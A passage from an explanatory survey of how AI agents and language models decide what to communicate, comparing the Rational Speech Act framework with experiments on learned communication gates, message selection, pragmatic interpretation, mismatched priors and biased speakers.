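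Kaman's *When to Communicate* (2026) replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent's beliefs are a set of probabilities over eight categories, and it sends a message to a partner only if the two agents' beliefs differ by more than a threshold. The rule measures this difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RSA also uses for the gap between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's. The silence rule depends on how much a message would reduce that gap, while Kaman's rule depends only on how large the gap is beforehand.

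| Gate | Success with 5 predators on a 10 × 10 grid | Success with 10 predators on a 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (IC3Net) | 89% | 31% |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 86% | 28% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 85% | 35% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 87% | 42% |
| Threshold of 1.0 | 87% | 35% |

The fixed rule did better on the large grid with a suitable threshold, but slightly worse on the small one. The advantage may be exaggerated, because the best threshold came from the same five runs that measured its success. Kaman's IC3Net agents took about 75 steps on the large grid, compared with the 52 that Singh and colleagues reported, and the best threshold reduced this only to 74.

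It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from silence. In another task, where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the gate never closed at any threshold, yet the agents with beliefs still usually scored better than IC3Net. Adding the beliefs may itself have helped the agents learn. The rule also compares an agent's beliefs with its partner's beliefs from the previous step. Separate machines could do this only by exchanging beliefs or modelling each other.

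### Dropping messages that wouldn't change an action

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, built something closer to the silence rule into the training objective. Their method, NDQ, scores the messages from one agent to another by

$$I(A;M\mid K)-\beta\,H(M)$$

Here *M* is the message, *A* is the action the receiver chooses, and *K* is what the receiver already knows from its own history and from other agents. The first term measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the receiver's action, on average, in nats. The second is a penalty equal to the entropy of the messages, which measures how much they vary, multiplied by a weight β.

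The first term has the same form as the gain in the silence rule, averaged over situations, but it concerns the receiver's action instead of the state. It would not reward the warehouse camera for saying "C is blocked" when the robot was going to take corridor A anyway.

NDQ messages are lists of numbers. Training pushes the numbers towards zero if they don't help the receiver choose, and the sender leaves out any that fall below a cutoff. If all of them fall below it, the sender stays silent. In StarCraft II, Wang and colleagues could remove more than 80 per cent of the communication without making the agents perform worse. Some complex tasks needed only one or two bits per message.

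Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to making a speaker stay silent when its message would be useless. But the designers wrote that principle into the objective, so the agents didn't discover it from the task reward. The training procedure also had access to every agent's history, which included information about the receiver that the sender wouldn't have once the agents acted on their own.

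The penalty for sending messages can also come from the network that carries them. *SANEmerg* (2026) uses a filter that ranks parts of messages by importance and sends more or fewer of them as the available bandwidth changes. It reports that this method used 46 per cent less bandwidth than existing methods and performed up to 28 per cent better. Another option is to penalize language models for each token.

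### Messages that have no effect

Counting the messages agents send doesn't show whether those messages matter. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. The paper shows that agents can develop positive signalling without positive listening.

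In one experiment, two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages without penalty and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed every round. After training, an agent's message predicted its next action fairly well, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans. But in 89 per cent of test games with two actions per agent, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. With eight actions, the figure was 99.9 per cent.

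Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the receiver. The senders' original messages still predicted their own actions just as well, although no receiver had ever seen them. The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for messages, the correlation almost disappeared.

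If an agent is usually silent in safe situations, its silence is correlated with safety, but this doesn't show that its partner has learned to treat silence as a sign of safety. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message while keeping everything else the same, and measuring how the receiver's choice changes. The equivalent test for silence would be to insert a message where there was none, or remove one, and see whether the receiver acts differently. Switching off the channel is less reliable, because a neural network may fail when its input looks unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

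Lowe and colleagues also consider it good evidence of communication if agents score higher with a channel than without one. But the size of that improvement depends on how well the agents without a channel have learned to do the task. In one task in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, agents without a channel learned to stand still and scored zero. A simple hand-written strategy of driving to one part of the arena and looking for the goal there scored 0.24 without any messages. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* therefore measures the benefit of communication from 0.24 instead of zero.

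## Language models as speakers and listeners for one another

Language models already share a language, unlike agents that have to invent their own signals. But they can still tell a partner too much, leave out a fact it needs, or misread a message that contains everything they need. Most of the models in the following experiments are small, with downloadable weights. They are weaker than the best models of December 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest models.

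### Do language models choose words as RSA predicts?

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, made an early direct comparison between a language model and RSA. They built reference games from TUNA, a collection of object descriptions, and scored candidate descriptions with both the RSA equations and Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They also tried different sets of alternative descriptions and different definitions of literal meaning. The two sets of scores had some positive correlation, but Jian and Siddharth didn't think it was enough to call the model a pragmatic speaker. Even a higher correlation would have needed a baseline, because a model that merely scores true descriptions above false ones will agree with RSA to some extent, even if its scores don't depend on how a listener would interpret the descriptions.

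Later tests used vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. According to *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), modern models tend to include unnecessary details and still often fail to single out the target. People also say more than they need to, as in "the small blue pin", but their descriptions seldom leave the target unclear. The paper also describes a speaker trained with a simulated listener that estimates where a person would look while interpreting each description. This training produced much better references than rewarding the speaker only for the listener's final choice, presumably because the estimated gaze shows which words helped.

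Models also differ from people when a pair plays repeatedly with the same objects. People soon replace a long description with a short name such as "the ice skater". *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Zhao and Conwell, who had models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) play with tangrams, which are abstract silhouettes. Unlike pairs of people, pairs of models didn't develop shared names. In a second study Bingham describes, models didn't shorten their descriptions or reuse the ones that had worked.

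Models seem better at using a shared history when they listen than when they speak. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025), open models had to identify the target from descriptions people had written during repeated games. Their accuracy rose sharply from trial to trial when they could see relevant earlier rounds. Without those rounds, they beat chance but did much worse than people.

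### Training a speaker on success and cost

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models to shorten their descriptions without examples of people doing so. Two models played a game with four images, each of which was the target five times. On every turn, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener guessed the target from each one. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that led the listener to the target over any that was longer or had failed.

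Under this rule, the speaker becomes briefer over successive rounds because the history changes what a listener can work out from a short phrase. The rule itself doesn't require each message to be shorter than the last. Suppose that in the first round a short phrase gives the listener 50 per cent confidence in the target and a long one gives 95 per cent. The long phrase is 0.64 nats more informative, so an RSA speaker would choose it if the penalty for the extra words were 0.3 nats. Once the listener has seen the short phrase used for that image, it may be 90 per cent sure. The long phrase is then only 0.05 nats more informative, so the speaker would choose the short one.

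Vaduguru and colleagues tested a speaker based on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from 2025, with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter while success rose by 16 per cent. With tangrams, its messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the last round, people also responded faster to it than to the comparison speakers. A second speaker, based on Pixtral-12B, played with GPT-5-mini as its listener, and its average message fell from 8.95 words to 7.74.

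Both parts of the rule were necessary. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7 per cent during the game. When the speaker was trained only for brevity, GPT-5-mini did little better than chance as the listener.

The training borrows RSA's idea that a useful message is informative and takes little effort to produce, but it doesn't use the RSA equations. Length matters only among descriptions that succeed, so nobody has to set a penalty in nats for each word. The speaker must describe something on every turn, so the experiment can't show whether it would learn to say nothing.

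### Training a listener to consider what else the speaker could have said

An RSA listener reasons that if the speaker had meant something else, she would probably have used different words. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained language models to reason this way in ordinary text. A model first wrote its own practice questions about implied meaning and discarded the half it was least confident in. It then answered the rest while instructed to compare what the speaker said with what she might have said instead. The researchers trained the model on its good answers with the instructions removed, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, with the model again acting as judge.

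They also trained a comparison model in the same way, but with general instructions to think about the meaning in context. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, the accuracy on three tests was as follows:

| Test | Before training | Trained without alternatives | Trained with alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (many kinds of implied meaning) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
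| Ludwig (whether a reply means yes or no) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA (what a figurative name refers to) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The full method gained 5.5 percentage points on average and the comparison model gained 3.0, so considering alternatives accounts for the other 2.5, a little under half of the improvement. The difference on PragMega is smaller than the sampling error, but the full method also improved Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

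On PragMega, cases where the models missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, but inferences that the context didn't support were no rarer than before. This is consistent with RSA, since a listener who imagines an alternative that the speaker would never have considered will draw the wrong conclusion from the speaker not saying it. Park and colleagues cite RSA as their motivation, but their models don't calculate its probabilities, and the tests cover only how the models interpret messages.

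### Does a model's listener follow its own speaker?

RSA's pragmatic listener reasons backwards from what the speaker would say. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Moore's paradox to test whether language models do this. The paradox is that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, the largest with 36 billion parameters, as well as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

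The models generally accepted the odd sentence less often than an ordinary one and more often than a contradiction, as people do. The models that reasoned before answering accepted the odd sentence 53 percentage points more often when a character called Robin was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet than when she was asserting it. The same change of context raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points.

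Basic RSA handles both situations badly, because its speaker may say anything true and nothing false. If it is raining and Robin has no idea, the odd sentence is true, so she may assert it. If she is reading aloud on a dry day, the sentence is false, so she can't read it out. Zheng and colleagues repaired this by replacing truth with permission:

$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto\frac{A(s,u)}{N(u)}$$

*A*(*s*,*u*) is 1 if the rules for what Robin is doing allow her to say *u*, and 0 if they don't. *N*(*u*) is the number of equally likely states in which *u* is literally true. Dividing *A* by *N* keeps RSA's preference for informative utterances. In the paper's four-state example, someone reading aloud may say either "it is raining", which is true in three states, or the odd sentence, which is true in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the first 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per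 cent.

For assertions, Zheng and colleagues compared a rule that allows Robin to assert only what she believes with one that allows her to assert only what her evidence supports. The rules give different results when, for example, she has seen inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe but still doesn't believe it. The evidence rule lets her say, "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is," while the belief rule has her say that it isn't safe. RSA's longer formula for uncertain speakers, described earlier, works much like the belief rule because it forbids any message that rules out something the speaker considers possible.

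The researchers then gave each model twelve situations and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Separately, they gave it each sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models followed the belief rule most closely as speakers, but often didn't apply it as listeners. Of the situations in which a model gave the odd sentence zero probability as a speaker, it still rated 2 to 34 per cent as possible when interpreting that sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning switched on, this rose to between 27 and 58 per cent. Unusual prior beliefs can't explain the mismatch, because a speaker probability of zero rules out a situation whatever its prior.

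The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. When the sentence appeared without context, the models rejected it in 70 per cent of their answers by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that assertion implies belief. They never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she was entitled to say. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the results cover only one kind of sentence. Still, they are a reason for designers to test whether two copies of a model understand each other before relying on them to do so.

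### When each agent holds part of the answer

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) turns RSA into a game for two language models. The speaker reveals one feature of the target per turn, and the listener replies with the objects that are still possible. The best feature to reveal is the one that rules out the most remaining objects. As in most reference games, the speaker knows everything that matters, but agents that work together have often each seen something the others haven't.

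Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, studied such teams and separated three requirements for a message to be useful:

- Sufficiency: the format of the messages can carry the information the decision needs.
- Selection: the sender identifies and sends the relevant facts.
- Utilization: the reader draws the right conclusion from what it receives.

Chu and Shen don't use RSA, but they score predictions by the negative log of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. This is RSA's informativity with the sign reversed, applied to a real reader. Their main models were Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and they used the small Gemma-4-E4B as a check.

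### When the format leaves out what matters

Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If each connector is equally likely, both agents estimate a 50 per cent chance of a match, whichever connector they have seen. Exchanging these estimates tells them nothing new, while exchanging the connector types tells them whether the delivery matches the order. Sharing only the estimates therefore loses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the match, even though both estimates are accurate.

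The tested version also included capacity and temperature. A product was compatible with an order if the connector matched and the product's ratings met the order's requirements. When the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them, all three models got 44 of 60 cases right. When a fixed rule forwarded the underlying facts to a model, the model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from the format. A program that always answered "no" would have done about as well as the formula, getting between 42 and 46 of the 60 cases right, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

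The connector example also creates a problem for the silence rule. To a reader who knows neither connector, "the customer ordered type A" leaves the chance of a match at 50 per cent, so the message has no gain when judged alone. If sending a message carried any penalty, both agents would stay silent and the reader would never learn whether the connectors match. The same message is worth 0.69 nats to someone who knows what the warehouse delivered. Speakers therefore have to judge a message by what it adds to the other information the listener will have, as in the collaborative version of RSA described earlier.

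Probabilities are sometimes enough. In another task, three agents each had a private sensor reading about whether a machine was faulty, and all of them saw the result of a shared inspection. The readings were independent once the machine's true condition was known. In that case, the correct way to combine the agents' odds is

$$O_{\text{joint}}=\frac{O_1\,O_2\,O_3}{O_S^{2}}$$

where *O*<sub>S</sub> is the odds of a fault given only the shared inspection. Suppose the inspection makes a fault 3 times as likely as no fault, and each sensor raises the odds to 7 to 1. Simply multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice gives the right answer, about 38 to 1. With this correction, reports from both Qwen models gave the exact joint probability in all 32 cases.

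Chu and Shen also varied how much information the format lost. Across nine settings, the theoretical loss was within 0.02 nats of the actual disadvantage of probability reports for Qwen3.5-27B. The match was less close for the smaller Qwen model because it made more mistakes of its own. A designer with a capable enough model could therefore calculate some losses from the structure of the task before running any agents.

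### When the sender doesn't know what to send

In the lookup task, one agent had an error code, and another had a manual listing whether each of 16 or 64 codes required service. If the agent with the manual didn't know the code, it had to send as much of the manual as would fit. If the agent with the code spoke first, the other only had to send one row. In theory, with 64 codes, the question takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1, while a message covering every code takes about 64 bits.

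With a limit of 64 tokens, asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100 for both Qwen models, while sending as many rows as would fit gave 74. When both agents could see the code from the start, each method scored 100, so the benefit of asking came from telling the sender what was relevant.

The models did even worse when they chose the rows themselves. The fixed rule fitted seven rows into the message, and the right one was among them 29 times in 100. Qwen3.5-27B sent an average of 4.9 rows and included the right one 19 times. Qwen3.5-9B sent 2.8 and included it 10 times. They did worse partly because the instructions advised sending at most five rows. A similar guideline lowered accuracy in the connector task when the agents took turns. It told the first speaker to send at most two facts, although three were relevant and would have fitted. Qwen3.5-27B then got only 53 of 60 cases right,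 compared with all 60 when the agents chose facts separately under a looser limit.

Asking first works only if the agent sends a usable question. Gemma-4-E4B failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually because it sent an empty message. It got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when it didn't ask first. The reader answered correctly whenever it received both the code and the right row.

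Qwen3.5-9B also occasionally sent empty messages, which the reader should have treated as a sign that it lacked the information to answer. All 18 of the reader's errors in conversations that began with the code holder came when the code was missing, yet it reported complete certainty in 17 of them.

### When the reader has everything it needs

A more compact format removed the advantage of asking. Chu and Shen encoded the manual in hexadecimal, in which each character stands for four entries. The whole of a small manual then fitted within the limit. For a manual of 1,024 entries, the complete table fitted in about 250 tokens, but the reader sometimes got the answer wrong. The results for Qwen3.5-27B were as follows:

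| Entries in the manual | Method | Tokens delivered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 64 | As many separate rows as fit | 61 on average | 74 of 100 |
| 16 or 64 | Ask first | 28 on average | 100 of 100 |
| 16 or 64 | Whole table, compact code | 19 to 33 | 50 of 50 |
| 1,024 | Whole table, compact code | 233 to 251 | 22 of 25 |
| 1,024 | The same, with more room to reason | 233 to 251 | 25 of 25 |
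| 1,024 | Ask first | 28 on average | 25 of 25 |

In the fourth row, the reader could use up to 4,096 tokens to reason. Raising this limit to 32,768 with the same message corrected all three errors, so the message already contained the answer.

Short messages also didn't minimize total computation. With the large manual, asking first delivered only 28 tokens but used about 42,600 tokens of computation per case, because it took three model calls. Reading the whole table used about 5,100. An RSA cost based only on message length would leave out this computation.

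### Three ways to lose information

RSA measures the value of a message with a single term, log L0(*s*|*u*). For a real team, the average loss can be split into parts that match Chu and Shen's three requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log L(y\mid m)]=H(Y\mid U)+\Delta_{\text{format}}+\Delta_{\text{selection}}+\Delta_{\text{use}}$$

Here *y* is the true answer, *m* is what the reader received, and *L* is the reader's probability for each answer. *H*(*Y*|*U*) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the reader had all the team's evidence and used it perfectly. The other terms are the extra losses at each stage:

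- Δ<sub>format</sub> is the loss from restricting the agents to a format, if they could send everything that it can express.
- Δ<sub>selection</sub> is the further loss because the agents send only some of this.
- Δ<sub>use</sub> is the further loss because the reader doesn't make the best use of what arrives.

In the simple connector example, exchanging probabilities makes the first loss 0.69 nats and the other two zero. Leaving out the correct row of the manual causes the second loss. With the complete table of 1,024 entries, the average loss is 1.16 nats, all of it from the third loss.

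In the usual RSA model, the modeller supplies the alternatives, the speaker knows how each one would affect the listener, and the literal listener, L0, interprets messages without mistakes. A failure of any of these assumptions could produce the same low informativity, but each failure needs a different remedy. For example, if the message format leaves out the connector type, better wording won't fix the problem. A more detailed message also won't help a listener that needs more time to reason.

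### An auction for the right to speak

Chu and Shen fixed how much the agents could send. Other researchers have tried to make agents decide when a message is worth sending. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, did this with an auction called DALA. All the agents were copies of gpt-4-1106-preview, a GPT-4 model from November 2023. Each agent drafted a message, and a trained network predicted how much the message would help the team. The agent's bid was based on this predicted value divided by the message's length. The auctioneer then accepted whichever set of messages had the highest total bid within the token budget.

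Each winner's reward fell by the value that the other agents lost because its message took up room. With room for only one message and bids of 5 and 3, for example, the winner's reward would fall by 3. Depending on its bid, an agent could send a full message, a summary or keywords, or stay silent.

| Method | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | Tokens | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | Tokens |
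|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 82.1% | 150,000 | 85.4% | 3.5 million |
| Debate between agents | 83.7% | 1.5 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| AgentPrune-R, which removes links between agents | 83.9% | 960,000 | 95.8% | 7.5 million |
| DALA | 84.3% | 380,000 | 96.2% | 6.2 million |

DALA was slightly more accurate than the best alternative and used fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens on MMLU is uncertain, because Fan and colleagues give DALA's total as 380,000 in a table and 181,000 in the text. A single agent used fewer tokens than any team and was only 2.2 points less accurate on MMLU, though the team had a clear advantage in mathematics.

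When Fan and colleagues removed the penalty for speaking, average token use rose from 3.2 million to 6.2 million and accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points. Under a tight token limit, agents stayed silent 33 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. With ten times as many tokens, that fell to 3 to 6 per cent. These rates show that the agents spoke less often when tokens were scarce, but not that other agents learned anything from their silence.

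DALA resembles RSA in weighing the value of a message against its cost, but it does not model how a listener interprets the message. It also divides value by length, whereas RSA subtracts the cost. Suppose one message is worth 10 points and takes 100 tokens, while another is worth 2 points and takes 10. Subtracting 0.05 points per token ranks the first message higher, by 5 points to 1.5, but dividing by length ranks the second higher, by 0.2 points per token to 0.1.

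The published formula also gives a bid of zero to any message below the average for that round. An RSA speaker would send every message worth its cost, even if others were better. Taken literally, the formula should silence at least one agent in every round, which is hard to reconcile with silence rates as low as 3 per cent.

### Sending the action, the state and the result

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, changed what the messages contained instead of charging for them. When agents share a conversation history, each message is a repeated expense. If ten later model calls reread a message of 500 tokens, it adds 5,000 tokens of input. Their method, PACT, lets an agent reason as much as it likes but keeps only three things for the others to read:

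- Action: what the agent did, or what the next agent should do.
- State: the evidence or observation behind it.
- Result: the output the next agent needs.

Huang and colleagues tested it with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from 2025. In one task, two agents each had half of the documents needed to answer a question. In the other, four agents in turn planned, criticized, revised and solved a problem. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, were as follows:

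| Method | Answer score with split documents (HotpotQA) | Tokens per problem | Average accuracy of the four-agent team | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, full history | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Free text, latest message only | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| Debate | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |
| PACT | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |

The answer score measures how closely the words match the correct answer, up to 100. PACT had the highest score in both tasks and used the fewest tokens, although it was only very slightly more accurate than debate.

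With Qwen3-8B and split documents, the full PACT message scored 69.9 and used 6,704 tokens per problem. When the agents shortened the message to only the result, the score fell to 64.3 and token use rose by 13 per cent. Leaving out the evidence apparently made the rest of the conversation longer. The cost term in RSA would favour the full message only if it also counted the messages that follow.

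PACT doesn't use RSA either. Its designers chose the three fields in advance, and the sender doesn't estimate what the receiver already knows. An agent would therefore report its evidence even to a partner that had just seen it. In Chu and Shen's terms, PACT is mainly a choice of format, while DALA is a way of selecting messages.

Huang and colleagues also added PACT to OpenHands and SWE-agent, two programs that use a language model to fix software. Both ran on Qwen3-14B and attempted 500 real problems. OpenHands solved 115 with PACT, up from 97, and used 10 per cent fewer tokens for each problem it solved. Its total token use rose by about 6 per cent because it solved more problems. With PACT, SWE-agent read 156 million tokens, down from 315 million, but solved 121 problems, down from 128.

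## When the agents misjudge each other or want different things

RSA assumes that the speaker and listener agree on what words literally mean, start with the same prior beliefs, know how deeply the other reasons, and want the same outcome. Agents built by different developers, or working for different people, may not meet any of these conditions.

### Different literal meanings

*Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) gives the example of a British speaker who says "boot" for the storage space at the back of a car, while an American listener thinks of a shoe. If an RSA speaker assumes that the listener shares her British vocabulary, raising α only makes her choose the misleading word more reliably.

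An agent can sometimes work out unfamiliar meanings by watching what others do. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) describes an observer who sees one agent send the message "0011" and another agent then move right twice and up once on a small grid. An agent heading straight for its goal would make those moves only if the goal were in the two right-hand columns and the top three rows. More examples of the same message narrow the possibilities. This method removes RSA's assumption that meanings are known in advance, but it relies more heavily on RSA's assumptions that the agents are cooperating and acting sensibly.

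### Reading too much into a plain speaker

Suppose the speaker in the game with the blue square, blue circle and green square ignores the listener and says a true word at random. The speaker is then equally likely to say "blue" for either blue object, so a listener that hears it should give the blue square a probability of 0.50. A pragmatic listener that assumes α = 4 gives it 0.89. If that listener acts whenever it is at least 80 per cent sure, it will act every time it hears "blue" and be wrong half the time.

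The opposite mistake is to take a careful speaker literally. The table compares the two mistakes by the listener's remaining surprise about the target, in nats, averaged over the three targets and the words the speaker might use. Lower values are better.

| Speaker | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener who assumes α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Says any true word | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Chooses words at α = 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

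The best result comes from a careful speaker and a pragmatic listener, and the worst from a plain speaker and the same pragmatic listener. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this ranking holds in any game where both sides receive the same payoff. They studied robots that learn what a person wants by watching her. A literal person simply does what is best for her, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot. Call the literal person H₀ and the robot that responds best to her R₀. H₁ is a person who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. The payoffs *U* then satisfy

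$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each person does best with the robot designed for her. The middle one holds because H₁ improves on H₀.

In one of their examples, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out considering it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees a person on the pavement. If she is literal, there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed, but a robot that assumes she is pedagogic will rule it out.

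Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, half of whom knew that a learner would rely on what they did. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach. The literal model described about 30 per cent of these people better than the pedagogic model did. In simulations, that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

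The simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* used word meanings that the listener had learned imperfectly. Speakers described one of five images by its colour, its shape or both, with a penalty for each word. The speaker that assumed a pragmatic listener averaged 1.09 words per message, compared with 1.24 for the speaker that assumed a literal listener.

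| Speaker's assumption | Accuracy of literal listener | Accuracy of pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| The listener is literal | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| The listener is pragmatic | 80.5% | 81.2% |

When messages became shorter, the literal listener lost 5 percentage points, and pragmatic reasoning recovered only 0.7 of them. Longer messages helped even the pragmatic listener, because it sometimes misjudged what a single word meant. The experiment didn't include a speaker who picked a true word at random, so it didn't test the most harmful mismatch in Milli and Dragan's ranking.

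Other listeners in the same work learned the meanings from either the explicit or the concise speaker, and all were then tested with the explicit one. Pragmatic listeners scored 84.8 per cent after learning from the explicit speaker and 83.2 per cent after learning from the concise one. Literal listeners scored 80.7 and 79.1 per cent, respectively. A designer who doesn't know how well a new partner reasons therefore has good grounds to start with explicit messages and shorten them only once the partner has shown that it understands.

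### Different ideas of what is obvious

A listener can correctly model how a speaker reasons and still misinterpret the speaker's silence if their priors differ. Suppose the backup monitor from the earlier example knows that a disk is faulty and so expects 95 per cent of backups to fail. It assumes that the operator also knows about the fault, but the operator does not and still expects 95 per cent of backups to succeed. Each message costs 0.5 nats and α is 7.

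When the backup fails, the monitor stays silent 96 per cent of the time because it considers the failure obvious. The operator expects the monitor to report any failure, so it infers from the silence that the backup succeeded, at odds of about 700 million to 1.

Neither the monitor nor the operator has reason to suspect a problem. The monitor believes the operator already expects the failure, and the operator had expected silence on about 91 per cent of nights. The mismatch would show only when a backup succeeded. The monitor would then announce the success, and the operator might wonder why it mentioned something so ordinary. With 95 per cent of backups failing, the first success would take 20 nights on average.

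An operator with no strong expectation would be safer. If it thought success and failure equally likely, it would expect a message in either case. Silence would leave its belief at 50 per cent and give it a reason to check that the monitor was working.

A disagreement is also less dangerous when both agents know about it, because it gives them a reason to speak. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves, roughly, that when two agents have different priors, each expects better evidence to move the other's beliefs, on average, towards its own prior. If the monitor had known that the operator expected success, it would have reported the failure. Designers can reduce the risk by giving both agents the same written list of states to leave unreported, so that neither has to guess what the other finds obvious.

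### Withdrawing an inference

Grice held that a listener can cancel an implicature without rejecting what the speaker literally said. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this after a speaker's instructions repeatedly lead them to the wrong conclusion. The models built structures from coloured blocks. An instruction might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it, without giving the second stack's height. People usually assume it should match the first.

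Two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural assumption about the missing detail was always right for Pia, but right in only 4 of the 12 cases for Lisa. The models saw the correct structure after every attempt, so they could learn how the speakers differed.

Bila and colleagues tested three leading models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three built more than 95 per cent of the fully specified structures correctly for both speakers, and remained confident about them. When the instructions were incomplete, the models were less confident with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points on a four-point scale for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT and Gemini also made the natural assumption less often with Lisa, while Claude made it equally often with both speakers. GPT and Gemini could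 therefore trust Lisa's explicit instructions while doubting the usual assumptions about what she left out.

In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If the answer identifies the correct structure, asking earns a net 5 points. Guessing with a probability *p* of being right earns 20*p* − 10 points on average, so a model should ask only if *p* is below 0.75. Once it has learned how each speaker gives instructions, it should ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia.

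| Policy on the 24 incomplete instructions | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make the natural assumption | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

None of the models came close to the third policy. GPT asked almost no questions and got 73.1 per cent of all structures right. Gemini asked Pia an average of 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, and Claude asked them 8.5 and 9.5. Gemini got 85.6 per cent right and Claude 89.4 per cent, but both lost many points by asking Pia about things they could have assumed. GPT's confidence had changed the most between the two speakers, but it didn't use that difference to decide when to ask.

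People were more selective. The 40 participants who asked at least one question asked Lisa 297 questions and Pia 220, even though they received no answers. The other half of the sample never asked anything. Still, these figures suggest that designers should test whether an agent acts on its uncertainty, not just whether it can report it.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

The agents in these examples at least wanted the same result. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when a speaker and listener want somewhat different results. In a simple version of what economists call the Crawford–Sobel game, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The speaker knows ω and sends a free message, and the listener then chooses an action *a*. Their payoffs are

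$$U_{\text{listener}}=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_{\text{speaker}}=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

The listener wants the action to match the state, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a bias *b*. If the listener believed exact reports, the speaker would add *b* to every report. If the listener then subtracted *b*, the speaker would add 2*b*, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be an equilibrium.

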